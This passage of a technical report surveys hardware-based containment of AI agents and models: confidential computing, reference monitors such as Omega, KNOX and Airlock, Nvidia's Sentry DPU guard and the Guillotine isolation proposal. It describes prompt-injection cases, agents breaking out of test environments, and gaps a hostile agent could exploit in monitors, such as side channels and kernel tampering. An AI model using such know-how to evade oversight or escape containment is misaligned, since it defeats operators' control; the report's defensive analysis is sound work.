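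If so, Vera Rubin closes the gap in Protected PCIe. But the evidence comes from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues examined only the H100, and VentureBeat cites no outside test. Nvidia also says the design protects the GPUs' memory, but that could mean a firewall like the H100's rather than encryption.

Attestation becomes harder at this scale. A customer has to check dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches and confirm that they belong to the same rack. Otherwise a host could pass on a genuine report from a machine somewhere else, or swap one part for another. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at Nvidia, described preventing such relay and substitution attacks as a challenge the industry still faces. They also pointed to inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

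### Who has said they use it

Nvidia names several AI developers that use or plan to use its confidential computing. Apple plans to use Nvidia GPUs in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple Intelligence requests on servers. SpaceXAI and Dell use Blackwell GPUs to protect SpaceXAI's model weights and customers' data on the customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes voice models, works with the security company Fortanix to protect its weights and the recordings of customers in regulated industries, also on the customers' premises.

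Weights are probably hardest to keep sealed when a model is installed on a customer's premises. The customer owns the building and can work on the machine undisturbed, and the hardware makers don't claim to protect against much of what the customer could try. The model's developer therefore relies partly on contracts and the customer's reputation. A cloud company also has physical access, but the developer can at least choose one whose staff have little reason to steal that particular model.

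*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that in 2025 only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode in production. By June 2026, the clouds adopting Nvidia's technology also included CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda, Nebius and SpaceXAI, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. CoreWeave made Vera Rubin NVL72 available on 1 October (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*), but customers can rent these racks without switching on confidential mode.

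Nvidia has since added an option for developers that would rather not use virtual machines. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October so that developers of frontier models can run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies. The developer operates and verifies the whole machine, and the server's owner is outside the trusted boundary.

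These announcements show that cloud providers and developers want the technology, but not how much of any developer's traffic runs on sealed hardware. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes design principles and does not announce a deployment.

### Copying a model and imitating it

Gu and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks without breaking into memory, by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. CPU and GPU confidential computing now encrypt that traffic, which makes such reconstruction harder, although the size and timing of transfers can still leak.

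Sealing the weights does not stop a customer from sending the model a large number of prompts and training another model to imitate its replies. This works just as well if the TEE is perfect, because the service has to send replies to its customers. Encryption between the customer and the TEE can make imitation harder to detect if it stops the model's owner from reading the prompts.

Imitation also gives the attacker only a separate model that resembles the original mainly on the kinds of prompts they collected, and they need a model of their own to start from and the computing power to train it. Stolen weights are an exact copy, which the thief can run anywhere and retrain to remove its refusals, out of the owner's sight. To make imitation harder, the owner can limit the number of queries per account, look for accounts that query the model systematically, and withhold details such as the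 probabilities behind each word. Caps on outgoing data, covered in a later section, are better suited to stopping weight theft, because a large model's weights take up far more space than ordinary text replies.

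## Can the planner be separated from the tools it calls?

Designers can separate a planner from its tools by putting a third program between them that checks each action before it takes effect. Hardware can protect this program from the planner, and three recent research designs use trusted execution environments (TEEs) for this. Omega, described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, relies on privilege levels inside one confidential virtual machine. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) compares each tool call with a plan made in advance. Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, and is the only one of the three that assumes the agent may be hostile from the start.

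### The reference monitor

Security engineers call the program between the planner and its tools a reference monitor. *Tether* (2026), a design for agents that work in a command line, traces the idea to James Anderson's work in 1972. Anderson set three conditions: every access must go through the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly.

Agents need such a monitor more than ordinary cloud services do. A programmer's code determines which calls an ordinary service makes, and each call carries credentials for a specific purpose. Forough and colleagues explain that an agent's language model instead chooses the calls based on whatever text it has read, so a prompt injection can redirect them without bypassing any login. They cite a test in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands ran successfully on agents that had no runtime isolation.

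According to *Tether*, many products use a second language model to review the agent's commands. The advantage of a monitor with fixed rules is that it always gives the same answer for the same command, and persuasive text can't change that answer. But the monitor has to determine what an action will do before allowing it. That is easy for a structured tool call, such as one that sends an email to a given address, and much harder for a shell command. Running the command to find out could delete files or leak data before the monitor can block it.

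Some actions also bypass the tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and later runs it. A monitor that checks only tool calls detects the request to run the script, but not the change the script makes to the project's history. ActPlane therefore enforces its rules in the operating system, where these indirect actions are visible. On its benchmark, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives and slowed agents down by 1.9%. The drawback is that this protection fails if the agent compromises its operating system.

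A monitor can also hold the agent's credentials. In most company deployments, credentials pass through the agent itself as it calls internal systems, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*. A compromised agent can therefore use them to do damage. Anthropic's hosted agents, described in the first section, avoid this with a software boundary. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, an append-only log of model calls, tool calls and results links the harness and the sandbox, so an operator can reconstruct a whole run. The three hardware designs aim to keep the rules, credentials and logs safe even if more of the software fails.

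### Omega: privilege levels in one virtual machine

The simplest hardware design would give every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Omega's designers rejected this because of the cost. An AMD server supports only about 500 such machines, and in their tests each one took about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead packs many agents into one machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to divide it. For every page of memory, the hardware records what each level may do with it:

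- **Level 0**, the most privileged, contains a small monitor that measures the software as it loads and sets the permissions of the levels below.
- **Level 1** contains a runtime that controls storage, the network and the GPU, along with an orchestrator that starts the agents and checks their actions.
- **Level 2** contains the agents and the service that runs the language model.

An agent at level 2 has no network or storage access of its own. To call a tool or message another agent, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the request against the policy and either forwards it or returns an error. In terms of Anderson's conditions, the orchestrator is the reference monitor, and the privilege levels should prevent agents from tampering with it.

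All the agents share level 2, so the levels do not separate one agent from another. The runtime separates them in software by giving each agent its own page tables. A bug in the runtime could therefore expose one agent's memory to another even if the hardware worked perfectly.

Omega's policies can list the tools, servers and other agents that an agent may contact. They can also restrict a call's arguments, limit how often the agent makes it, or require the user's approval. For example, a shopping agent could have permission to buy only one item from one shop, so that hidden text on a web page could not make it buy two. The runtime records every action and policy decision in a tamper-evident log and returns the relevant part to the user with the result.

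Attesting everything from scratch took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, which would be slow to repeat for every request. Omega instead measures these parts once and stores the results. For each later request, it adds measurements only of what is new, such as the user's input and policy and the output, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Omega's designers used an automated prover to show that a valid report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the attestation built into the CPU and GPU works correctly.

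The designers tested the policies with five kinds of attack on agents with mock tools. In one, hidden text told the agent to email the user's secret keys to a stranger. Each scenario had 20 prompts, and the designers ran it ten times. About 98% of the attacks succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, although for one kind of attack the policy worked by asking the user to confirm. Because the designers wrote a policy to suit each scenario, the test shows that the engine enforces its rules, but not that ordinary users would write the right ones.

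Blocking a bad call also did not always mean the agent completed its task. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions. Hostile text cut this to 71.2%, and adding the policy raised it to only 81%. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model needed to answer a request.

On web tasks, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. It took 7% more time on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% more than containers, both of which used a GPU without confidential mode. It also used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential machines.

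The prototype behind all these figures did not include the privilege levels, so the tests ran without the hardware boundary between the agents and the orchestrator that is central to the design. The designers measured the time to switch between levels and back, about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That seems plausible, because an agent makes only a few such switches per turn, but it doesn't show whether the finished boundary would be secure. Anderson's condition that a monitor be small enough to test thoroughly would also be hard to meet, because the software at level 1 includes Linux and an orchestrator written in Python.

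### KNOX: a plan fixed in advance

Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision before selling them. A regulator needs reliable evidence of what an agent did, but the company doesn't want to hand over its weights. KNOX runs the models on an H100 GPU and inside a confidential virtual machine that uses Intel's TDX. It gives the regulator a signed record.

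KNOX divides the planner's work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside content the agent later reads. The executing model carries out the task, so it reads web pages, emails and tool results that may contain hostile instructions.

Before the task begins, the planning model writes an ordered list of the tool calls it expects, with their parameters. KNOX turns this list into a policy manifest that also contains the applicable regulations, the conditions for stopping, and the system calls the tools may make (requests to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file). A signed statement ties the manifest to the user's original request, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive manifest.

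**The reference monitor.** Suppose a user wants the agent to fetch some product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. The manifest lists a call that fetches the reviews, followed by a call that sends an email to the colleague's address. One of the reviews contains hidden text telling the agent to write to someone else, and the executing model falls for it. The monitor compares hashes, and allows the proposed call *a* at position *j* only if

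H(a) = H(e_j)

where H is the hash function and e_j is the expected call at that position. The address is different, so the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the email. It would also block a correct call made out of order.

The monitor cannot detect what a tool does once it is running, so KNOX also uses Linux security features to limit the system calls, files and resources available to the process that runs the tools. These limits depend on the plan. If no tool in the plan needs to start another program, the kernel blocks the process from starting one. In a test of 100 forbidden system actions, the monitor alone stopped 74% and the two layers together stopped all of them. This supports ActPlane's argument that checking tool calls is not enough.

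**The execution record.** KNOX records every action, including the ones it blocks, and links the entries in a chain:

c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ n_i ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of entry i, n_i is its sequence number, and ‖ joins the values. Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the final value of the chain. The hardware signs that final value, along with a hash that describes how the work branched if there were several agents. Any number of regulators can then recompute both values and check them against the signature without seeing the weights.

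Duddu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the record. The TDX report covers the software that the machine loaded at launch, and the manifest lists the permitted system calls, but neither proves that KNOX installed the matching restrictions in the kernel. The paper later says that a regulator can confirm offline that the kernel enforced a ban on network access, but by its own account such confirmation needs an extra measurement that KNOX doesn't yet make.

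The tests used 40 sets of tools from a prompt-injection benchmark, with placeholder functions replacing the real services. Three models of 8 to 14 billion weights carried out the plans. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that matched. An exact comparison should give this result, so the tests mainly check that the code works.

With all the checks on, producing the evidence added less than 0.1% to the running time for a single agent and at most 0.42% for several agents in parallel. These percentages are low partly because the models take seconds or minutes to run, while producing the evidence takes tens of milliseconds. They leave out the overhead of running the models inside TEEs, which Duddu and colleagues put at less than 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

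Exact matching limits which tasks KNOX can handle. An agent looking for the cause of a failing test has to read the output of one command before it can choose the next, so nobody can write out its calls in advance. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions as a test result, but paying customers would probably be less willing to accept this.

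KNOX also trusts both of its models. The threat model assumes that they are standard open-weight models from trusted public sources, and that the attacker controls only the outside content the executing model reads. But the planning model writes the list of permitted actions, so if it had harmful goals, it could list harmful actions and the monitor would allow them. Trusting the models is awkward in a regulatory sandbox, because the regulator presumably wants to test their behaviour too.

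The last weakness is that a hash comparison can't determine whether a disclosure of personal data is lawful. For example, a hospital may be allowed to send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company. KNOX uses a third language model to judge each disclosure based on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of data and the terms of the transfer. This judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the executing models, but only 81.8% of those by Google's Gemma. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. The signed record proves which judge ran and what it output, but a regulator still has to test how often that judge is right.

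### Airlock: two virtual machines

Omega and KNOX put the monitor in the same confidential virtual machine as the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that this keeps the host out but can leave the monitor exposed if the agent takes over the machine. Omega's privilege levels should reduce this risk once they are implemented. In KNOX, the monitor runs on the same kernel that confines the tools, so an agent that defeated the kernel could also reach the monitor.

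Airlock builds on OpenShell, an open-source runtime from Nvidia that uses the operating system's kernel to isolate agents. In OpenShell, a supervisor controls which connections an agent may open, and a small helper called the broker runs alongside the agent and intercepts its network calls. Airlock leaves the broker with the agent but moves the supervisor to a second confidential virtual machine, the Airlock machine. The agent's machine can reach the outside only through two devices, one for network traffic and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both.

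Arm's confidential virtual machines do not normally work this way, so Abdollahi and colleagues changed the Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that keeps such machines apart. Their version removes all memory that the agent's machine shares with the host, and creates one region that only the two virtual machines can access. Each machine submits a policy that names the other's measurement. The firmware connects them only if the policies agree, and nobody can change the policies afterwards.

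In Airlock, the agent's harness and its local tools, such as the command line, still run together in one machine. Airlock separates the agent and the code it writes from the network, the stored files and the credentials, but not from each other. Code written by the model could therefore take over the harness, but would not gain any real credentials by doing so. Anthropic's hosted agents instead run the harness outside the sandbox.

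#### One request through Airlock

Suppose the agent wants to book a trip through a website that requires a secret key.

1. **The agent makes the request.** It has a fake key, which it includes in the request. The broker intercepts the network call and forwards it.
2. **The request crosses to the other machine.** A driver puts it in the shared memory and notifies the Airlock machine through the firmware. The host can't read the request and plays no part in delivering the notification.
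3. **The supervisor checks it.** The user's policy lists the permitted destinations. The supervisor compares the request with that list and also checks the type of request, such as whether it fetches data or submits it. A forbidden request goes no further.
4. **Airlock records the connection.** If this is a new encrypted web connection, Airlock sends a record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The connection waits until the service confirms the entry.
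5. **The request leaves.** The supervisor has replaced the fake key with the real one, so the website accepts the request. The traffic goes through the Airlock machine's own network card, and the reply returns by the same route.

An agent that has taken over the broker, or even its machine's kernel, can skip the first step and write anything into the shared memory. It still can't reach new destinations, because the supervisor treats every message as an untrusted request. The real key also stays on the other side, unless the website repeats it in a reply.

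File requests work similarly. The agent's kernel passes file operations to the Airlock machine, which works out which file each one refers to and rejects any path that leads outside the agent's directory. A policy engine then allows or refuses the operation. The log has a separate entry for each file the agent creates, renames or deletes, but combines reads and writes into one entry per open file. Airlock sends these entries to the ledger every two seconds by default, and file operations don't wait for them.

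The file checks apply rules based on which user account makes the request, but the agent's kernel supplies that information, which may weaken the checks. An agent that controls the kernel could presumably claim to be a system process, so the rules for system processes would matter as much as the user's own policy for the agent.

The external ledger is there in case the Airlock machine is also compromised. An attacker who controlled that machine could use the credentials and write false records from then on, but could not change earlier entries. At most, the attacker could hide the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. New encrypted connections have no such gap because each one is recorded before it proceeds.

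#### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that the design worked. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board, using software in place of the CCA hardware features that the board lacks.

The evaluation of Airlock used 12 tasks from a benchmark for personal agents. Four depended mainly on the disk, four on memory and computation, and four on the network. Each task ran six times with Airlock and six times on unmodified OpenShell inside one confidential virtual machine. The agent was OpenClaw, which used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. Both setups had three virtual processors in total, but with Airlock the agent's machine had only two of them.

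| Measurement | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Total time per task, with the external ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Local system time, network-heavy tasks | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |
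| Bulk socket throughput | | 4.1 to 13.5 Gbit/s | −51% to −70% |

Local system time covers the agent's own commands, file operations and processing, but not waiting for the model or remote services. It rose by a third, but the user would notice a much smaller slowdown because model calls took more than 70% of the total time. With a faster model, Airlock's share of the delay would grow.

The 7% figure is approximate because an agent doesn't take the same steps every time. The disk-heavy tasks ran 4% faster with Airlock, but the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Overall, local system time per step rose by 28%. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

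Most of the ledger's overhead came from waiting for confirmation. Each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second, and a task opened about 15. The loss of bulk throughput would slow an agent that downloads large datasets but would have little effect on one that mostly exchanges text with a model.

File access slowed less, by at most 14% in most tests, but the wait was 2.5 times as long when the agent's machine had to confirm that each small write had reached the disk. Abdollahi and colleagues expect real CCA hardware to reduce the overhead, mainly because newer chips can deliver signals from devices without involving the host. The baseline also ran inside a confidential virtual machine, so the results exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

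These tests measured speed and whether the functions worked. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of the design, and Abdollahi and colleagues do not report testing the prototype against a capable agent. They added about 12,600 lines of code to existing software, 629 of them in the firmware. But the Airlock machine also contains a full Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor, and a flaw in any part of the machine that handles the agent's requests could let the agent in. The best argument for the design is that the agent can reach this software only through two devices and the firmware's small interface.

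Airlock depends on changes to the firmware, so moving it to Intel's or AMD's chips would require help from those companies. Abdollahi and colleagues also suggest moving the supervisor's work to a data processing unit, the kind of separate processor that the next section covers.

### How much each design trusts the agent

| | Omega | KNOX | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile, and may cooperate with the agent |
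| Agent | Untrusted until measured, then assumed to match its measurement | Both models trusted, but outside text may mislead the executing model | Hostile from the start, including its kernel |
| What separates the monitor from the agent | Privilege levels, missing from the prototype | The shared machine's kernel | Separate confidential virtual machines |
| What the monitor checks | Tools, arguments and messages to other agents | Each call against an exact plan | Files, network destinations and request types |
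| Who holds the log | Omega's runtime | The monitor, with a hardware signature | The Airlock machine and an outside ledger |

Of the three, only Airlock is designed to keep its guarantees when an agent attacks its own operating system. Omega and KNOX defend against an agent misled by hostile text, but only if it misbehaves through channels that the monitor checks. Omega's threat model explicitly excludes components that an attacker compromises after Omega has measured them. This is a serious omission for agents, which constantly read untrusted text. Omega's privilege levels might still contain an agent compromised this way, but its designers do not promise that.

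Separate virtual machines do not guarantee protection from a hostile agent either. *AgenTEE* (2026) also uses Arm's CCA, and runs the agent and third-party applications in separate confidential environments with an overhead of less than 5.15%. Abdollahi and colleagues, some of whom worked on both systems, say that AgenTEE does not account for malicious agents. Airlock adds the requirement that everything the agent sends or stores pass through a supervisor designed on the assumption that it will be attacked.

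But Airlock's checks are coarser than those of Omega and KNOX. Its supervisor can limit an agent to one email service, while Omega can also limit the recipients, and KNOX can require one exact address. Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock is compatible with such tool-level policies, which would run on top of its file and network checks. Even a combined system could not stop an agent from misusing an action that the policy permits, a problem that a later section covers.

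## Can a separate processor guard the way in and out?

A separate processor can guard an AI system's connections if they all run through it. The workload shares less hardware with such a guard than with a supervisor running on the workload's own processor, so it has fewer ways to spy on the guard or switch it off. Nvidia announced one such guard, Sentry, in September 2026. It runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. Guillotine, the proposal by Mickens and colleagues, would isolate the guard more thoroughly but needs new chips. Both designs rely partly on reading the workload's memory, which confidential computing prevents.

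### What a guard shares with the workload

In Omega, KNOX and Airlock, the monitor and the agent run on the same processor. Mickens and colleagues explain why this is risky even if the two programs have separate memory. A processor that switches between two programs keeps traces of both in its caches and in its branch predictors, the circuits that guess which instruction comes next. Privilege levels stop one program from reading the other's data directly, but they don't remove these traces. A hostile agent could time its own operations, infer what the monitor had been doing, and use that to plan an escape.

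Nvidia is more concerned about plain tampering. Ordinary security software runs on the machine it protects, so an intruder who takes over that machine can disable the software. A DPU is a separate computer. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and up to 128 gigabytes of memory, and connects to the server over PCIe. An agent that has taken over the server's kernel still has to attack the DPU separately.

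Even with a separate chip, a bug in the code that reads the agent's messages could let the agent in, a risk Airlock also faces.

### Nvidia's Sentry

Nvidia (2026) presented Sentry on 28 September, after several AI developers reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. Sentry works alongside OpenShell, the runtime that Airlock also builds on. OpenShell runs on the same CPUs as the agents and confines them in software, while Sentry runs on a separate processor, a BlueField-4, in the same server. The model runs elsewhere, and the server can reach it only through the BlueField-4.

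This path is a useful place for a guard. Each new prompt contains the result of the last tool call, so Sentry can see what the agent has just read and the model's proposed next action without relying on the agent to report them. Cutting the path also stops the agent from planning further, although a script it has already started could keep running.

Nvidia (2026) describes two main components. The first, Tower, is a proxy that passes messages between the agent and the outside world. Tower decrypts the agent's traffic on the DPU and checks each request against the operator's rules. Specialised AI models can also classify the messages, either before Tower forwards them or in parallel, to detect drift in the agent's behaviour.

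The second component, Argus, inspects the server's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device copy data from memory without help from the CPU. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel and uses a map of that kernel's data structures to find the running processes, open files and network connections. It can then compare each running program's hash with the hashes of the programs in the original container image. Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* lists what can trigger an alert, such as a program that was not in the image, a hidden process, or a process that takes its input from a remote connection.

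Sentry combines the two kinds of evidence. Its rules can depend on which container a request came from and whether that container's processes are intact, so Sentry could refuse a well-formed request because an unknown program sent it. A related service, Vault, applies the same idea to files. The DPU presents networked storage to the server as if it were a local disk, and checks which process is requesting a file before allowing access.

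#### What memory inspection can miss

An agent that has taken over the kernel can change the data structures that Argus reads in the server's memory, so in that case Nvidia goes too far in calling this memory "the authoritative source of truth" about what the system is doing. Argus checks for hidden processes, a well-known trick of this kind, but an intruder with full control of the kernel has others.

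Argus pauses between scans for a period the operator sets, so it could miss something that starts and finishes during a pause. The DPU also can't stop the server's cores through DMA, so the memory can change while Argus is reading it.

Nvidia expects containers started from one image to behave alike, so the comparison with the original image works best for services that always do the same thing. It is poorly suited to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. If the agent compiles a program, Argus may raise an alert about legitimate work. If it writes a Python script, the script runs in the approved Python interpreter, whose hash is correct whatever the script does. Argus also checks the arguments that started a program, but these would be hard to predict for an agent that writes its own scripts.

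Sentry's view of the network has gaps as well, since traffic between GPUs over NVLink does not cross the DPU, as WWT notes.

#### Performance claims and tests

Nvidia's figures for Sentry and the software it builds on are impressive:

- Sentry can quarantine a threat within milliseconds, even if the host is compromised, according to Nvidia's product page.
- The DPU can detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that also install nothing on the host, and can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Nvidia.
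- Sentry lets a system carry up to 20% more agents, a claim reported in 金融界's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，为企业级AI智能体提供运行隔离与行为监控* (2026). The gain presumably comes from moving security work off the CPU.

Nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published a test of Sentry. *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but this peer-reviewed paper tests only memory inspection, and eight of its nine researchers work at Nvidia. The system ran on a BlueField-2, two generations older than the chip in Sentry, and detected threats 4.3 times faster than earlier research systems. It could monitor tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host, and could cut an infected machine off from the network.

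A newer chip and a slower baseline might explain the difference between 4.3 and 1,000, but Nvidia does not describe the comparison behind its larger number. More importantly, quick containment helps only after something has identified the problem, and none of these figures measures how often Sentry would recognise a misbehaving agent or stop a harmless one.

Sentry already exists as part of Nvidia's OpenShell reference architecture, which the company opened to customers on 21 October, according to 金融界. The design uses the Vera CPU and the BlueField-4, so customers don't have to wait for a new kind of chip.

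### Guillotine

Guillotine would separate the model from its supervisor inside the server's main processor by running them on different cores. The supervisor could access the model's memory, but not the other way around. Each group of cores would also have its own caches, so the model could not find traces of the supervisor's activity in a shared cache.

The model's cores would have no direct connection to any device. Mickens and colleagues describe how a request would reach one:

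1. The model's core writes the request into a small region of memory that both groups can use, and sends a signal to one of the supervisor's cores.
2. The supervisor examines the request. If it is reasonable, the supervisor operates the device itself.
3. The supervisor puts the result in the shared region and signals the model's core.

A filter limits how many signals the supervisor's core receives, so the model can't overwhelm it. The same procedure applies to network cards, disks, GPUs and industrial equipment. Guillotine also forbids the common shortcut of letting a virtual machine drive a device directly, because the supervisor has to monitor every exchange.

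Guillotine would supervise the model much more closely than Sentry does. Sentry monitors the traffic that leaves the server and periodically inspects memory, whereas Guillotine's supervisor could stop the model between two steps of a calculation and examine both its memory and its registers. This would probably slow the model down, because a large model constantly sends work to its GPUs and every request would have to wait for the supervisor. Mickens and colleagues give no measurements of this delay.

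Guillotine would also prevent the model's cores from creating or changing executable code after startup, so the model could not rewrite the program that runs it. An agent that compiles and tests software would therefore need a sandbox on another machine, and that sandbox would need its own guard.

If the supervisor or a human administrator detects a problem, Guillotine can move through six levels of isolation. The milder levels restrict the model's connections or close them all while leaving its memory available for study. At the fourth level, Guillotine turns off the power and disconnects the cables, and at the last level it destroys the hardware, for example by fire or flooding. Three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to loosen it. The supervisor's cores and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the system goes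 to the fourth level automatically.

The 2025 paper presents a design but reports no prototype. The divided cores and their private wiring need new chips, and a chip maker would have to decide that enough customers wanted them. Operators could add other parts of the design to existing equipment, including the voting rules, the cable disconnects and a software check on device requests. Mickens and colleagues also want a mathematical proof that the supervisor's software is free of certain bugs. Researchers have produced such proofs for small systems, including the seL4 kernel, but the work is slow.

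The supervisor can reliably stop a command to an industrial valve, but only if Guillotine's misbehaviour detector has identified opening the valve as dangerous.

### Guards on physical machines

For some physical machines, engineers have made this judgement easier by checking the movement instead of the plan behind it. The robot maker ABB sells an option called SafeMove, in which a safety controller monitors an industrial robot while the main controller directs its motion. An engineer sets limits, such as a maximum speed for the tool and zones it must not enter. The safety controller uses the robot's position sensors to calculate the tool's position and speed, and stops the robot if it breaks a limit.

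This check does not depend on the program that plans the robot's path, so it works the same whether a person or a language model wrote the path. It is also simple enough to test thoroughly, because it compares a few measured numbers with fixed limits. But a robot that moves slowly and stays inside its zone can still mix the wrong chemicals or damage the part it is holding.

A hardware interlock can keep a software error from causing harm, as the history of two radiation therapy machines shows. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, which gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that could stop the machine. The Therac-25 relied more on software for these protections. One of the software errors behind the overdoses also existed in the Therac-20,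 but there it had only blown fuses because the protective circuits kept the beam off.

These guards need a safe state to fall back on. A radiation machine can turn off its beam, and a robot arm can usually stop where it is. A drone in flight cannot safely cut its motors, so its guard would need to be able to land it. That would make the guard a more complicated program, and more likely to contain errors.

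### Looking into a confidential virtual machine

Argus has to read memory from outside the workload, but a confidential virtual machine hides its memory from everything outside it. Schwarz and Rossow (2024) state in *00SEVen* that AMD's SEV-SNP blocks every kind of outside inspection, including reading memory or processor registers and inserting forensic code. Intel's and Arm's designs create the same conflict.

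Nvidia's documents do not make clear whether Argus can inspect confidential virtual machines, whose memory is encrypted. *DOCA Argus Service* says that Argus can inspect bare-metal, virtualised and containerised workloads, but does not mention confidential virtual machines. Neither do the requirements and limitations in the longer Argus guide. *DOCA Documentation v3.2.0* lists added support for two more hypervisors and, in beta, for Nvidia's Arm-based processors, but those entries do not mention encrypted memory.

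Argus requires a setting that weakens another hardware protection. Servers have a circuit called the IOMMU, which restricts the memory that each device can reach. On a host with virtual machines, Nvidia tells customers to put the IOMMU in passthrough mode, which lifts that restriction for devices under the host's control. On a server without virtual machines, customers may also turn the IOMMU off.

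Confidential virtual machines need the IOMMU. Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* lists it among the things the host checks before starting one. On AMD servers, the Linux kernel versions that introduced support for SEV-SNP hosts do not enable SEV-SNP if the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode. With those versions, a server set up for Argus according to Nvidia's instructions could not run SEV-SNP guests.

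The setting creates a risk for ordinary servers too. Argus needs permission to read all of the server's memory, so anyone who took over the DPU could also read it. The DPU therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base for everything on that server.

The proxy half of Sentry could still work with a confidential virtual machine, since the machine's traffic has to leave through the network. The machine would have to accept Tower as the other end of its encrypted connections, and Tower could then read the prompts and replies. If the cloud company runs the DPU, the company can then read the data that confidential computing was supposed to hide from it. A customer could first ask for attestation of the DPU's software, which Nvidia says BlueField supports, but would also have to accept what that software does with the prompts.

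#### An inspector on the inside

Schwarz and Rossow solve the inspection problem by putting a small inspection program inside the confidential virtual machine. They use the same AMD privilege levels as Omega, running the inspector at the most privileged level and the operating system at a lower one, so even an intruder who controls the operating system cannot alter the inspector. The machine's owner checks the inspector's attestation, connects to it over an encrypted channel, and can then read memory and registers, pause the system, or set a trap that triggers when a program accesses a certain page of memory.

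They built a working prototype and tested it on real rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. They designed it for customers such as banks that want to find intruders, but the same method should work on an agent that has taken over its own kernel.

This gives up the advantage of a separate chip, because the inspector and the workload again share a processor and its side channels. It also depends on the hypervisor, which controls when each part of the virtual machine runs. Schwarz and Rossow assume the intruder and the cloud operator do not work together. If they did, the operator could delay an inspection while the intruder removed the evidence. Airlock's threat model allows for such cooperation between the host and the agent.

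The inspector also sends its results only to the virtual machine's owner. A company that rents a confidential virtual machine for its own agent can use an inspector to watch that agent, but a cloud operator that hosts somebody else's agent still cannot see the agent's memory.

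## What do limits on connections and bandwidth achieve?

Limits on connections reduce the damage that a compromised or misused system can do, and they can work before anyone recognises misbehaviour. Network partitioning restricts which machines a server can reach. Outgoing caps restrict how much data can leave a data centre, which slows the theft of a large model's weights. Caps on the links between chips are instead meant to stop someone who owns many chips from combining them to train a large model.

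### Partitioning the network inside a data centre

A GPU server usually connects to two networks. The front-end network links it to users and storage, and the back-end network links its GPUs to those in other servers. BlueField DPUs, the processors that run Sentry, already guard the front-end network in many clouds. Back-end traffic goes through separate network adapters that Nvidia calls SuperNICs, and software on the server has traditionally configured them. That is a problem when a customer rents a whole server without a virtual machine, because the customer then controls the software that sets the network rules.

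BlueField Astra, which Nvidia announced in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, moves this job off the server's main processor. As Nvidia describes it, a new rule takes effect in three steps:

1. The cloud company sends the rule to the BlueField-4 through a management port that is separate from the customer's network.
2. The BlueField-4 programs each SuperNIC over a dedicated connection, without involving the server's CPU.
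3. The SuperNIC's hardware enforces the rule on the traffic that passes through it.

The customer can send data through the SuperNICs but cannot see or change their settings. For example, a rule could let a customer's servers connect only to each other. An agent that took over a server's operating system still could not open a connection to another customer's machines.

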